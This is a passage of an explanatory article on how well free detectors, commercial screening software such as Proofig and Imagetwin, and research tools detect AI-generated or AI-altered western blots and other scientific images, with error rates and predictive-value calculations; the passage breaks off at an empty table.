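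The people tempted to reverse a result may also differ from those who fabricate whole experiments. Paper mills need pictures of experiments that nobody performed, while reversal suits a scientist who has spent months on a study and got a disappointing answer.

Researchers could alter images to reverse a result long before generative AI. *ChatGPT's ability to generate realistic experimental images poses a new challenge* points out that readers judge the amount of protein in a blot entirely by how dark the bands are. Anyone who could darken a band in Photoshop could therefore change the finding. Doing this well took some skill and could leave a seam or a repeated patch, whereas an author using an image generator only has to describe the change.

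The image is rarely the only evidence in a paper. A study of xenograft tumours usually also reports their weights or volumes, and many blots come with a chart of measured band darkness. An author who alters the image to reverse the result has to falsify these numbers too, and each one could introduce a contradiction. A blot published without measurements is therefore easier to falsify.

### An edit that redraws everything

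As with the moved tape measure, the editing program may have redrawn the whole picture, not only the part the user wanted to change. *Seeing the Edit* (2026) reports that detectors trained on such pictures responded mainly to a trace the program left across the whole image. Such a detector might correctly flag a redrawn blot without showing which band the user had changed. It might also flag a blot whose author had only asked for a cleaner background.

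Tests on news pictures suggest that edits of this sort are hard to catch. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 systems, both purpose-built detectors and general AI models such as Gemini, on images that had circulated online. Twenty of the altered photographs came with their originals. For 17 of the 20 pairs, most of the systems classified both versions as real.

One of the 20 image pairs closely resembles a reversed experimental result. Someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and rejected the altered version. The sample is small and includes no scientific images, but most of each picture accurately recorded a real place, just as most of an altered blot resembles a real experiment.

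### Gosselin's test of free detectors

An earlier study, *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* (Gosselin, 2025), tested three free web detectors on 48 blots generated entirely with ChatGPT in May 2024 and 48 real ones. The real blots came from papers published in 2015, before AI image generators were widely available. Gosselin cropped every image tightly to four lanes and counted a detector score above 50% as "fake".

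| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is It AI? | 95.8% | 54.2% | 0.90 |
| Hive Moderation | 18.8% | 87.5% | 0.51 |
| Illuminarty | 70.8% | 41.7% | 0.54 |

"Is It AI?" missed only two of the 48 fakes, but it also flagged 22 of the 48 real blots. Hive Moderation flagged few images of either kind. Illuminarty flagged most of both, and it gave half of the real blots a score above 81%. Its scores for the fakes were hardly any higher, so an editor who read 81% as the chance of fraud would be misled.

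Gosselin then cropped the same blots to their two middle lanes. The sensitivity of "Is It AI?" fell to 58.3% and its specificity rose to 91.7%, while its AUC stayed at 0.90. The detector still ranked fakes above real blots about as well as before, but it gave the smaller crops lower scores, so fewer images of both kinds passed the 50% mark. Journals usually print blots as narrow strips, so a detector's result for the same experiment could depend on how closely the author trimmed the figure.

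In the paper's *Review History*, published by PeerJ, one reviewer reasonably worried that Gosselin had set up a straw man by testing the first three suitable tools from a Google search, none of which had been built for blots. The reviewer repeated the search and got a different set. The reviewer also thought it unfair to give a detector only two lanes, since no tool can judge an image with almost no information. The submitted abstract had said that detectors made it impossible to determine authenticity with confidence. Two reviewers objected to the word "impossible", and the published version refers to "significant challenges" instead.

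The objection limits what the study can show about detectors in general. But Gosselin wanted to know what would happen if an editor or reviewer used the tools that are easiest to find, and a Google search is a sensible way to choose tools for that purpose. Luo and colleagues chose theirs on much the same basis, so their results have the same limit.

A detector's record on other pictures is a poor guide to its performance on blots. *SynCred-Bench* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial services on 600 AI-generated notices, receipts, charts and other document-like pictures. Hive, which was nearly useless on Gosselin's blots, caught 75.2% of these fakes and wrongly flagged only 0.9% of real documents. AI or Not, the best detector in Luo's test, caught 53.7% and wrongly flagged 6.7%. Hive may have improved between the two studies, or a whole page may contain more information for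 it to use than four grey bands do.

### What changed between the generators

Gosselin made the fakes with DALL·E 3, which ChatGPT used at the time. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes it as a system that generates a new image from a text prompt. Gosselin could not reliably control how many bands appeared in a blot and thought ChatGPT had trouble with the words "band" and "lane".

In March 2025, OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025), it could take images as well as text as input, transform those images and follow detailed instructions. A user could now upload a real blot and ask for a change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports further gains in realism, detail and instruction following in the version that Luo's team used.

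According to the same document, OpenAI adds an invisible watermark and a record of origin to the generator's images. A detector that could read either mark would have identified any altered image that still carried it. The AUCs in Luo's test are far too low for this to have happened, so the services either did not check for the marks or could not read them in these files.

Both studies tested "Is It AI?" and Illuminarty. "Is It AI?" had an AUC of 0.90 in Gosselin's study and 0.73 in Luo's, and the confidence intervals don't overlap. Illuminarty performed close to chance in both.

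The better generator may explain the fall, since *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) found that existing detectors also did worse on ordinary pictures from GPT Image 2, OpenAI's newer model, and Google's Nano Banana 2. But the two blot studies also differed in other ways. Luo's set included tumour photographs, and each altered image had a real counterpart with nearly the same content. Gosselin's fakes and real blots shared only their subject, so a detector could have picked up on incidental differences, such as the age of the real blots. The company behind "Is It AI?" may also have changed its detector in the two years between the tests.

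The results are already a little out of date. OpenAI has since released a successor to the generator Luo's team used, and the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* reports that it edits images more consistently and retains more of their details, which would help someone reversing a blot. One of Gosselin's reviewers suggested that detectors aim for the more modest goal of reliably recognising images from the previous generation of models. Journals could then find old fakes in published papers even if they couldn't stop new ones.

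### What a flag is worth

Half of the images in both studies were fake, so a journal, where fakes are rarer, could trust a flag less. An editor can calculate the positive predictive value for any share of fakes:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × share of fakes) ÷ (sensitivity × share of fakes + (1 − specificity) × share of real images)

Suppose a journal runs 1,000 blots through "Is It AI?" and 10 of them are fake. Based on Gosselin's figures, the tool would flag 95.8% of the fakes, or about 10, and 45.8% of the 990 real blots, or about 454. The editor would have to investigate about 464 flagged blots, of which about 2% are fake.

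Now suppose that 200 of the 1,000 blots are fake.

| In 1,000 blots | 10 fakes | 200 fakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes flagged | 10 | 192 |
| Real blots flagged | 454 | 367 |
| Share of flags that are right | 2% | 34% |

The tool is equally likely to flag a given fake, or a given real blot, in both cases. A much larger share of its flags are right in the second case only because there are more fakes to find and fewer real blots to flag by mistake. In Gosselin's test, half of the blots were fake, and 46 of the 68 flags (68%) were right.

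"Is It AI?" flags 95.8% of fake blots and 45.8% of real ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a blot is fake by about 2.1 (95.8 / 45.8). Odds of 1 to 99 become 2.1 to 99, which is still only about a 2% chance that the blot is fake. Odds of 1 to 4 become 2.1 to 4, or about a 34% chance.

Gosselin's specificity figure comes from just 48 real blots, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 67%. Across that range, if 10 of 1,000 blots were fake, the tool would wrongly flag between roughly 320 and 590 real ones, and only 1.6% to 2.9% of its flags would be right.

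When fakes are rare, reducing false alarms helps more than catching every fake. With the two-lane crops, "Is It AI?" would catch only about 6 of the 10 fakes, but it would wrongly flag about 83 real blots instead of 454. Almost 7% of its flags would be right. A detector that did as well on blots as Hive did on documents would catch about 8 fakes and wrongly flag about 9 real blots, so nearly half of its flags would be right. Neither Gosselin nor Luo and colleagues found a public tool that performed nearly that well on blots.

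Gosselin suggests using detectors only on papers that already look suspicious, such as those whose authors have had several retractions. Doctors use some tests this way, on patients with symptoms rather than on everyone. Testing only suspicious papers would move the journal from the 1% case towards the 20% case without changing the software. But something other than the detector has to identify those papers, and it would probably miss one from a scientist with a clean record who reversed a single disappointing blot.

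## The screening software journals use

Large publishers mostly screen figures with paid software built for scientific papers, not with the free web detectors that Gosselin and Luo's team tested. The two best-known products are Proofig, founded by the life scientist Dror Kolodkin-Gal, and Imagetwin, launched in 2022. Chemistry World reports that Springer Nature, Elsevier, Taylor & Francis and the Royal Society of Chemistry use both. Both began as tools for finding copied images, and good evidence shows that they help with this. Their makers later added checks for AI-generated images, but there is much less evidence that these work.

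### How the software finds a copy

An editor uploads the manuscript to the software, or the journal's submission system sends it automatically. The software first cuts each figure into its separate panels, since a copied micrograph may be one of a dozen pictures in the same figure. It then compares every panel with every other, which means 4,950 comparisons for a paper with 100 panels. Technology Networks' *New feature to tackle fake images in science* gives the limit for one Proofig report as 500 panels, which would require 124,750 comparisons.

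Comparing pixels directly would miss a copy that someone had rotated or resized. In a flyer for journals, Proofig AI (2025) says its software can find copies despite scaling, rotation, flipping and partial overlap. Both programs are proprietary, but Imagetwin mentions "matched keypoints" on its product page, and keypoint matching is a standard way to find altered copies.

A keypoint is a small feature that a program can find again in another picture, such as the corner of a cell or the edge of a speck. The program records the pattern of light and dark around each keypoint relative to the feature's own size and direction, so the record barely changes if someone enlarges or rotates the image. It then pairs up keypoints from two panels that have similar records. One such pair means little, because many specks look alike. The program therefore checks whether a single combination of rotation,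 resizing and shift would move the keypoints in one panel onto their partners in the other:

x′ = ax − by + h

y′ = bx + ay + k

Here (x, y) is a keypoint's position in the first panel and (x′, y′) is its partner's position in the second. The numbers *a* and *b* set the rotation and change in size, while *h* and *k* set the shift. Each pair of keypoints gives two equations, so two pairs determine all four numbers. If thirty more pairs fit the same numbers, the panels almost certainly share a source. A program can catch flipped copies by repeating the comparison with one panel mirrored. If two photographs partly overlap, the matching keypoints all lie in the area they share.

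This method works badly on images with few distinct features. A blot band is a smooth smudge, which may be why *ImageTwin* (2023), a post on the blog Science Surf, calls the software "notoriously bad with Western blots". The post gives no error rate, and the blogger had worked with Imagetwin's founder before the company cut ties.

The software also searches for each panel among published images. Proofig AI says its database has more than 180 million images from open-access papers, and Imagetwin's has over 150 million, according to Information Today's *Wiley strengthens its research integrity efforts for images*. Checking 100 panels against 180 million images would take 18 billion detailed comparisons, so search systems of this kind typically store a short numerical summary of each image, look up the most similar summaries and compare only those images in detail.

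Checking images against a database of published ones can't reveal that a paper mill has sent the same picture to several journals at once. The image integrity consultant Mike Rossner describes a planned remedy in *Publishers should be transparent about the capabilities and limitations of software* (2023), a guest post on the Scholarly Kitchen blog. Publishers would share access to submitted manuscripts through a platform called the STM Integrity Hub, and software would compare each manuscript with thousands of others.

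If the software finds no matches, the author probably didn't reuse a picture, but this doesn't show that the experiment took place, because a newly generated image has no copy to find.

### From a flag to a decision

Someone has to judge each match the software flags, because many are legitimate and others are accidents. Authors often print a whole micrograph beside an enlarged part of it, or use one control image for several comparisons. Kolodkin-Gal points out that a microscope gives no warning when researchers photograph part of a slide twice, and that changing the magnification makes the overlap hard to notice.

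The most detailed account of this work comes from the American Society for Microbiology (ASM). *ASM incorporates Imagetwin to address image duplication and preserve scientific accuracy* (Chaturvedi, Hibbard and colleagues, 2025), published in the society's journal *mBio*, describes a year-long pilot at all 15 ASM journals. Imagetwin scanned every accepted manuscript that contained suitable images. An image specialist reviewed each flagged match, then used Photoshop's "Difference" function to check those not ruled out. The function subtracts one picture from another and shows black wherever the two are identical. Only matches that passed all three checks went to the ethics staff, who asked the authors for an explanation and, if necessary, the original data.

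If the answer was unsatisfactory, the ethics staff consulted the journal's editors, including the editor-in-chief. This happened with 12 manuscripts. The editors asked for new experiments in three cases, accepted data from replicate experiments in another three and revoked acceptance in the remaining six.

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) began earlier, using Proofig at nine journals from January 2021. Evanko reports the results up to May 2022 in *Use of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Tool for Detecting Image Duplication*. In-house editors chose manuscripts with suitable images, ran the software before provisional acceptance, and reviewed its findings before contacting authors.

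| | AACR with Proofig | ASM with Imagetwin |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2021 to May 2022 | March 2023 to March 2024 |
| Manuscripts screened | 1,367 | 2,627 |
| Manuscripts with concerns after staff checks | 207 (15%) | 410 (16%) |
| Manuscripts with duplications | 195 (14%) | 248 (9%) |
| Withdrawn, rejected or acceptance revoked | 5 (0.4%) | 6 (0.2%) |

The two rows of concerns aren't quite comparable, because AACR's were all about duplication, while ASM's included 125 manuscripts with unmarked splices and 37 in which authors had adjusted only part of an image. ASM staff used other tools to look for those problems.

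Only 12 of AACR's 207 queries turned out not to involve a duplication, which is a good result for the software and the editors together. The editors had already discarded flags they thought were wrong, and neither society reports how many its staff discarded, so these figures don't show the software's own false-alarm rate.

Most authors gave an innocent explanation. At AACR, 131 of the 207 manuscripts were classed as unintentional duplication and 58 as deliberate reuse for presentation. These categories come from the authors' own replies, and a dishonest author would also have blamed a mix-up. ASM's authors had often forgotten to replace a placeholder image or had taken a file from a mislabelled folder. A journal can correct such a paper by accepting a replacement image, but it may never learn whether the first image was a mistake.

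ASM's pilot found duplications in 9.4% of the 2,627 manuscripts that Imagetwin screened. The abstract incorrectly gives this figure as 3.9%, which is 248 out of all 6,416 accepted manuscripts, including those with no suitable images. Chaturvedi and colleagues compare their 3.9% with the 3.8% in Bik's 2016 survey and conclude that duplication has not become more common. But every paper in Bik's survey contained the term "Western blot", so most of them presumably had suitable images, and 9.4% is the fairer comparison. The higher figure doesn't prove that authors have become more careless or dishonest, because software catches copies that people miss, and ASM also looked for images reused from earlier papers, which accounted for about 5% of its duplications.

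Other screening programmes report higher rates. *Research integrity framework*, a case study by the service company KnowledgeWorks Global, says that 887 manuscripts passed Imagetwin screening and 321, or 27%, were sent back to their authors. Octym's *AI-generated figures in science* (2026), a post from a manuscript-checking service powered by Proofig, cites the image integrity analyst Jana Christopher, in whose experience 20–35% of manuscripts checked at acceptance raise an image query and 1–8% have their acceptance withdrawn. Journals differ in the images they publish and in what they query, so these figures can't show which software works better.

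### Whether the software beats the eye

In *A Quantitative Study of Inappropriate Image Duplication in the Journal Toxicology Reports*, the sleuth Sholto David checked 715 papers carefully by eye and then again with the Imagetwin software. David found inappropriate duplications in 115 papers, including 41 missed in the first search.

A second look might have found some of those 41 without software. Reviewers of the preprint also objected that one person had made every judgement, and they asked for examples of false alarms. The Science Surf blogger says that Imagetwin produces many false alarms and that nobody knows the true number of duplications in the journal. Without that number, the study can't show what share of duplications the software finds.

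In a smaller test at AACR, five editors checked 27 manuscripts by eye and then with Proofig. They found 5 duplications by eye, taking an average of 8 minutes per manuscript, and 11 with Proofig, taking 4.4 minutes. Already knowing the manuscripts probably saved them some time in the second round, but it is less likely to explain why they found twice as many duplications.

Checking before publication also saves work later. ASM spent an average of 1.5 hours resolving each figure problem before publication, compared with up to 10 hours afterwards. Even so, at that average the 410 manuscripts in the pilot would have taken 615 hours. A typical duplication required about 14 emails, and the hardest cases required up to 42. After the pilot, ASM moved the scan to the revision stage so that editors would find problems before accepting a paper.

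### Science, Springer Nature, MDPI and Wiley

On 4 January 2024, *Science* announced that all six journals in its family would use Proofig. Staff run the software after the authors have revised a paper, according to the University of Rhode Island's *Science Journals to Investigate Image Fraud with AI Tools*. Editors first look for an obvious reason for a match, such as an enlarged detail, and ask the authors only if they find none, according to *All Science journals will now do an AI-powered check for image fraud*, an Ars Technica report reprinted by Proofig AI. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief, wrote that a trial had caught papers that should not be published, but *Science* did not say how many.

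Springer Nature built its own tool, SnappShot. The first version, released in December 2023, looked only for gels and blots duplicated within one article. Welschot (2024) reports in *AI in Research Integrity* that by August 2024 testers had used it to retract or withdraw "dozens of articles". The company's announcement, *Springer Nature unveils two new AI tools to protect research integrity* (2024), says that SnappShot signals when staff should examine the images and does not decide whether a paper goes forward. A later company page, *Harnessing technology to strengthen research integrity*, says that the tool also compares images with a growing library of known problem cases, and that developers are still extending it to microscopy. According to Proofig AI's *The Challenge of Detecting AI-Generated Nanomaterial Images*, Springer Nature uses Proofig for the life-science papers in its *Nature*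 journals.

MDPI, a large open-access publisher, signed a multi-year agreement with Proofig in September 2025 after a pilot. ALPSP's *MDPI and Proofig AI partnership strengthens research integrity in biomedical publishing* (2025) says the rollout began with selected biomedical journals and should eventually cover all relevant submissions. Kolodkin-Gal called the pilot's results "excellent", but that gives little indication of how many flags were correct.

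Wiley chose Imagetwin. In a pilot, the software found more than three times as many image problems as human reviewers did, according to Information Today. This figure comes from the companies themselves and doesn't show how many of the extra problems were real. Wiley is starting with fields such as biomedicine and materials science, where it considers the risk greatest.

### The checks for generated images

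Both companies now also sell detectors that look for statistical traces of an image generator. Octym says that generated images differ from those made by microscopes and cameras in noise, texture and the balance of fine and coarse detail. A detector learns these differences from examples and estimates the probability that a generator made a given image.

Proofig AI designed the detector it launched in 2024 for images from what it called "the most widely used image generation model". The detector now covers six types of image: microscopy, histology (stained tissue), cell plates, animal imaging, medical scans, and blots and gels. Imagetwin says its detector can also identify the model that probably made an image.

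Proofig AI's *AI-Generated Image Detection* gives the company's own accuracy figures:

| Image type | Fakes correctly flagged | Real images wrongly flagged | Real images tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 95.41% | 0.0093% | 200,000 |
| Western blots | 97.68% | 0.0020% | 250,000 |

The false-alarm rates amount to about 19 micrographs and 5 blots wrongly flagged as fake. With a detector this accurate, few flags would be wrong even where fakes are rare, so it would largely avoid the problem that made the free tools useless. The company's figures correspond to a *d*, the measure of how well a reader or tool separates fakes from real images, of about 5.4 for micrographs and 6.1 for blots. The best free detector in Luo's test had a *d* of about 1.1.

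The company does not say how many fakes it used, which generators made them or how heavily they were compressed. All three affect how often a detector succeeds. Gosselin and *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes* did not test Proofig or Imagetwin, so their results neither support nor contradict Proofig's claims.

### Rossner's test and the founder's reply

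The invented nanomaterials in the article by Besford and Faria's team provided a small outside test of Proofig. Chemistry World reports that the software missed the generated images when Rossner ran it, but flagged one of the figures when Kolodkin-Gal ran it afterward. They may have used different settings, software versions or copies of the images. Whatever the reason, the result an editor gets could depend on who runs the program.

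Kolodkin-Gal replied that the company sets the detector to raise very few false alarms, to avoid overwhelming editors and accusing innocent authors. This means "some AI-generated images may slip through on the first pass". The setting is sensible where fakes are rare. At the company's claimed rate, the detector would wrongly flag about one in 10,000 real micrographs.

But this trade-off can't fully explain the misses. The company's figures assume a very low false-alarm rate, and at that setting the detector supposedly still catches 95% of fake micrographs. If that held for nanomaterials, it should have flagged nearly all the fakes in the article. It seems more likely that these pictures differ from the ones the company used to measure its accuracy. The six image types that Proofig covers come mostly from biology and medicine. Proofig AI's *Representative training categories for detecting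 AI-generated images* includes, for example, pictures of glowing markers in live animals. A detector trained on such images may not recognise a fake electron micrograph of a particle. The company says it updates its detector continually, so the detector may also have improved since Rossner's test.

One article is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that an editor can't assume a micrograph is real just because Proofig did not flag it.

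### Bik's assessment and the detail lost in compression

Elisabeth Bik, who did her 2016 survey by eye, now uses both Proofig and Imagetwin. In August 2026 she told Times Higher Education that they were very helpful for scanning large numbers of papers, although she and other sleuths still check by eye. But she called them "not currently very reliable" for detecting generated images. The tools sometimes miss such an image or flag it with low confidence, and they may flag low-contrast pictures from older papers that are probably real. Chaturvedi and colleagues had written a year earlier that tools for finding AI-made images lacked robustness and consistent reliability.

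Bik gave no counts, but her experience of false alarms is hard to reconcile with Proofig's claim that they occur in one in about 10,000 micrographs. Image quality may partly explain the difference. Bik said that by the time a paper is published, heavy compression has removed the "pixel-level detail that the camera once had".

Octym concedes that compression and resizing can make a real image look more suspicious and a fake look cleaner. JPEG, a common format for photographs, compresses a picture by dividing it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describing each block as a mixture of coarse and fine wave patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more roughly for the fine ones. If the rounding step is 20, a fine pattern with a strength of 7 becomes 0 and disappears. People hardly notice the loss, but camera noise and the traces of an image generator both lie largely in this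 fine detail.

Compression interferes less with matching duplicates than with detecting generated images, because the larger features of a cell or a speck survive moderate compression. This may be one reason the same software can be useful for finding copies but unreliable for finding generated images.

Journals can avoid some of the loss by screening submitted files before preparing them for publication, so they may get better results than Bik does from published papers. But many honest authors compress their figures to fit them into a manuscript, and a forger can do so on purpose.

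### The missing error rates

Rossner argued in 2023 that publishers should release the images they use to test screening software, together with the results for each type of image and manipulation. If a program found every copied micrograph but only a quarter of the copied blots, staff would know to check blots by eye.

A commenter speaking for the STM Integrity Hub agreed that users should know a tool's limits, but warned that publishing too much detail would help people evade it. Rossner answered that publicity about image screening at the *Journal of Cell Biology* had never lowered the rate of manipulation there, so knowing about a program's weaknesses was unlikely to encourage more. That answer is not entirely convincing, because knowing that a journal screens images is different from knowing which fakes its software misses. Still, editors need published error rates, and a forger with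 access to the software could do without them by generating pictures until one passed.

In a comment on the post, Proofig supported Rossner and proposed assembling a large collection of papers, with and without problems, on which two or three independent experts had agreed. The accuracy figures Proofig now publishes for generated images cover two image types and come from its own tests.

Rossner also described an author who answered an accusation of duplication by running the image through an algorithm that found nothing. The copy was obvious to the eye, and the editor did not simply accept the defence. An author accused of generating a micrograph could also point to a clean report, but the editor would be unable to tell by looking whether the image was generated.

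## Research detectors built for scientific images

Proofig and Imagetwin keep the workings of their detectors secret. University researchers often publish how theirs work, along with the code and test images, so others can try the detectors on new fakes. *GAN-Blot* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these published detectors, both built for western blots, on new fakes. Both had scored well in their makers' own tests, but neither could reliably recognise them.

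### What a detector measures

Generated blots show the same kinds of bands as real ones, so many detectors first remove the visible content. A common method takes each pixel's brightness and subtracts the average of its four nearest neighbours. A pixel with a brightness of 131 whose neighbours average 129 becomes 2. Broad shapes such as bands nearly cancel out, leaving a faint layer of grain called the noise residue. This grain comes from the specimen, the camera and any later processing in a real image, and from the program's calculations in a generated one.

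Mandelli, Cozzolino and colleagues (2021), in *Forensic Analysis of Synthetically Generated Western Blot Images*, saw no significant difference by eye between the residues of real and generated blots, but a program could measure one. For example, it counted how often each pair of grey shades occurred exactly eight pixels apart, then summarised these counts as a few numbers describing the texture.

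Another way to examine the residue is to compute its frequency spectrum, which describes a picture as a mixture of repeating patterns and gives the strength of each. For example, a row of pixels with brightnesses 102, 98, 102, 98 and so on is an even grey of 100 plus a pattern that repeats every two pixels. Apart from the even grey, its spectrum has a single peak, at that spacing. Random grain contains a little of every pattern, so its spectrum has no tall peak.

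Many generators compute a small grid of numbers and expand it in stages into an image. This process, called upsampling, can produce such peaks. In some older generators, each number spreads over three pixels along a row, but the starting points are only two pixels apart. Every second pixel therefore receives two contributions and the others only one. A flat row of 1, 1, 1, 1 becomes 1, 2, 1, 2 away from the edges, and in two dimensions this makes a checkerboard. Training evens out much of the difference, but a faint pattern can remain.

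Newer generators often avoid the checkerboard by enlarging the grid first and blending neighbouring values afterwards. This can leave a subtler trace. Suppose a program enlarges the row 10, 20, 14, 18 by inserting the average between each pair:

10, **15**, 20, **17**, 14, **16**, 18

If a detector subtracts from each pixel the average of its two neighbors, the result is exactly zero at every inserted pixel but not at the original ones between them. This regular pattern also appears as a peak in the spectrum. Real generators blend pixels in more complicated ways, but the principle is the same.

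A peak does not prove that AI made an image, because ordinary software can leave a similar trace when it enlarges a real photograph. Cardenuto, Mandelli and colleagues (2024) explain in *Explainable Artifacts for Synthetic Western Blot Source Attribution* that researchers first developed this kind of analysis to detect resized photographs. Cardenuto and colleagues made the peaks clearer by cutting the residue into small squares and averaging the squares' spectra. They did this because a generator's pattern should run through the whole picture, whereas bands appear only in some places.

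Other detectors use features that a neural network learns from many real and fake images. Engineers can also start with a network such as CLIP, which has already learned to describe ordinary pictures, and train a simpler program on its output. These methods can pick up differences that nobody thought to measure. But the difference a detector uses may be an accident of its training images, and it is hard to identify because the network has millions of adjustable numbers.

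### The first detectors for synthetic blots

Mandelli's team cut 50 squares from each of 284 real blots, which gave 14,200 real images. They trained four generators and made 6,000 fakes with each. Three were GANs (Pix2pix, CycleGAN and StyleGAN2-ADA) and the fourth was a diffusion model. Pix2pix and CycleGAN turned a map of band positions into a blot, while the other two produced blots without a map.

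The team tested two kinds of detector, neither of which was trained on fake blots. One was trained on real and generated pictures of subjects such as faces and animals. The other was trained only on real blots and flagged anything unusual. The table gives their AUCs for untouched files, files saved as JPEGs at a quality setting of 80, and files shrunk to half size and enlarged again.

| Generator | Photo detector: untouched | JPEG | Resized | Blot detector: untouched | JPEG | Resized |
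|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pix2pix | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| CycleGAN | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Diffusion model | 0.96 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Both detectors did well on untouched files, but the photo detector lost most of its ability to tell real from fake after compression or resizing. Its AUC of 0.20 for resized diffusion images is worse than guessing, since it usually scored the real blot as more likely to be fake than the generated one.

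The blot detector performed better, especially on the diffusion images, but its scores somewhat overstate how well it would work in practice. The team tried 40 texture measures and reported the best result for each generator. For StyleGAN2-ADA, only four of the 40 gave an AUC above 0.8. An editor with a suspicious blot would not know which generator might have made it, and so could not tell which measure to use.

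### Tracing a blot to its generator

A paper mill that uses an image generator can avoid the repeated backgrounds that exposed the mill with the tadpole-shaped bands, but its blots may still share traces left by the generator. Cardenuto's team hoped to link a mill's papers through these traces, and tested the idea on blots from the same four generators.

A program trained on real blots and on blots from all four generators assigned up to 99.6% of new images to the correct source, compared with 20% for random guessing. But it could only choose among those five sources, so it would have assigned a blot from any other generator to one of them, however poor the match.

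A harder test used programs trained only on real blots. The team trained them on published blots and tested them on raw files from the data repository Figshare, then did the reverse. Accuracy, averaged over real and fake images, fell to 86.5% at best. This is an upper limit, because the team chose the cut-off between "real" and "fake" that gave the best result on the test images.

They also trained a separate program on each source and assigned each image to the source whose program scored it as most typical. The best version was right 94.5% of the time. The method could be extended to label an image "unknown" when no program scores it as typical enough, which would suit real investigations better.

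In a preliminary technical report, *Robust Source Attribution of Synthetically Generated Western Blot Images*, Hyatt, Thiruvathukal and Moreira (2024) also traced blots to their generators through the frequency spectrum. They say their method detected fakes, including compressed ones, better than earlier methods did. Their project page, *Robust Attribution of Synthetically Generated Western Blot Images*, illustrates why the method works. Average blots from different sources often look much alike, but their average spectra differ in the finest patterns.

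Correctly identifying the generator used to make a blot may still reveal little about who made it. If a mill had trained its own generator, the trace could link its papers much as the tadpole-shaped bands did, but so many people use ChatGPT that two papers containing blots made with it may have no other connection. Cardenuto and colleagues stress how serious a false accusation would be, so they want detectors to give a clear explanation of each decision.

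### Finding the altered part of a real blot

*Localization of Synthetic Manipulations in Western Blot Images* (Manjunath, Negroni and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for real blots in which only a small part, such as one band, has been changed. The detector scores overlapping squares of 32 by 32 pixels, each shifted four pixels from the last. It then gives each pixel the average score of all the squares that cover it, which produces a map of suspicious areas.

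The team trained the detector on blots from Mandelli's collection, then altered 456 real blots by hand. To add or remove bands, they used DALL·E 2 or an AI tool called Cleanup, or pasted in generated material with an ordinary image editor. The AUC for separating altered from real pixels was 0.97 or higher for all three methods, although the detector had not been trained on output from DALL·E 2 or Cleanup. Manjunath and colleagues suggest that these tools leave traces similar to those of the diffusion model in the training set. The AUC was lower on lung scans with altered areas, between 0.70 and 0.76.

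The detector also correctly passed 99.3% of the pixels in 1,950 untouched blots. The remaining 0.7% averages about 460 pixels per blot. An editor could ignore these pixels if they were scattered singly over every blot, but if they formed solid patches in a minority of blots, each patch could look like a forged band. An editor would need to know how many real blots the detector wrongly flags, and can't work that out from the share of pixels.

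### New fakes for the blot detectors

Shao's team built a generator that takes a map of where the bands should be and a real blot whose background and contrast it should imitate. They trained it on 4,000 blots from papers that journals had retracted or readers had publicly questioned, and used it to make 45,861 fakes. The collection also includes 346 real images from a laboratory, some cropped.

They first ran six general detectors, designed mainly for photographs and faces. One test used 1,640 randomly chosen fakes, and another used 360 that someone had checked to make sure they looked plausible. The last column below shows how often the detectors wrongly flagged blots in a set of 1,654 from published papers.

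| Detector | Random fakes flagged | Inspected fakes flagged | Published blots wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 30.8% | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| UnivFD | 25.3% | 0.8% | 22.1% |
| Effort | 18.0% | 18.9% | 28.5% |
| FatFormer | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LNCLIP-DF | 0.3% | 0% | 0.1% |
| NPR | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

RINE was the only detector that could noticeably separate random fakes from published blots, and it could not do so with the inspected fakes. Effort flagged real blots more often than fakes. The last three detectors rarely flagged real blots, but only because they labeled nearly every image real.

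The two blot detectors did no better. Shao's team retrained the detector from Manjunath and colleagues with its published code and data. The retrained detector separated that group's real and fake blots as reported, but gave the new fakes scores close to those of real blots. Its scores for real laboratory blots were spread almost evenly from "real" to "fake". The method from Cardenuto and colleagues has 120 possible combinations of settings, with a median accuracy of 49.5%, where guessing would give 50%. Only four combinations exceeded 60%.

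Shao's team adapted the new generator from StyleGAN2, and Mandelli's collection already contained blots from a version of StyleGAN2. Training the same basic design on different images and in a different way was apparently enough to change the traces that the detectors relied on. The team also submitted examples from one figure to Proofig and Imagetwin, and neither found any AI-generated images among them, though this test was too small to give an error rate.

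Shao and colleagues did not test the effect of compression or resizing. Their fakes defeated the detectors without either.

### Whole figures and a change of generator

*SciFigDetect* covers complete figures instead of single panels. It contains 72,965 real figures from open-access papers and 150,807 generated ones. For each generated figure, AI programs wrote a detailed description based on a paper and one of its figures. Google's Nano Banana Pro or OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5 then drew a new figure from it. Another program scored the new figures for accuracy, appearance and logic, and rejected those that scored too low.

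About four-fifths of the real figures are experimental figures, and the rest are illustrations and method overviews. Most of the diagrams come from papers on AI topics, so the collection is probably mostly explanatory images and data visualizations. Results on it may not apply to micrographs or blots.

Without further training, nine existing detectors caught between 0.2% and 15.3% of the fakes, while correctly accepting 89% to 100% of the real figures. A different cut-off would not have helped much. The detectors' average precision, which measures how well they rank fakes above real images whatever the cut-off, was between 49% and 76%. A random ranking would score about 67%, because about two-thirds of the figures were fake.

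The researchers then trained the detectors on scientific figures. They kept all figures from the same paper in the same data split, so that a detector could not train on one figure and be tested on another from that paper. The table shows the results for two of the strongest detectors.

| Detector and training fakes | Real figures accepted | Google fakes caught | OpenAI fakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
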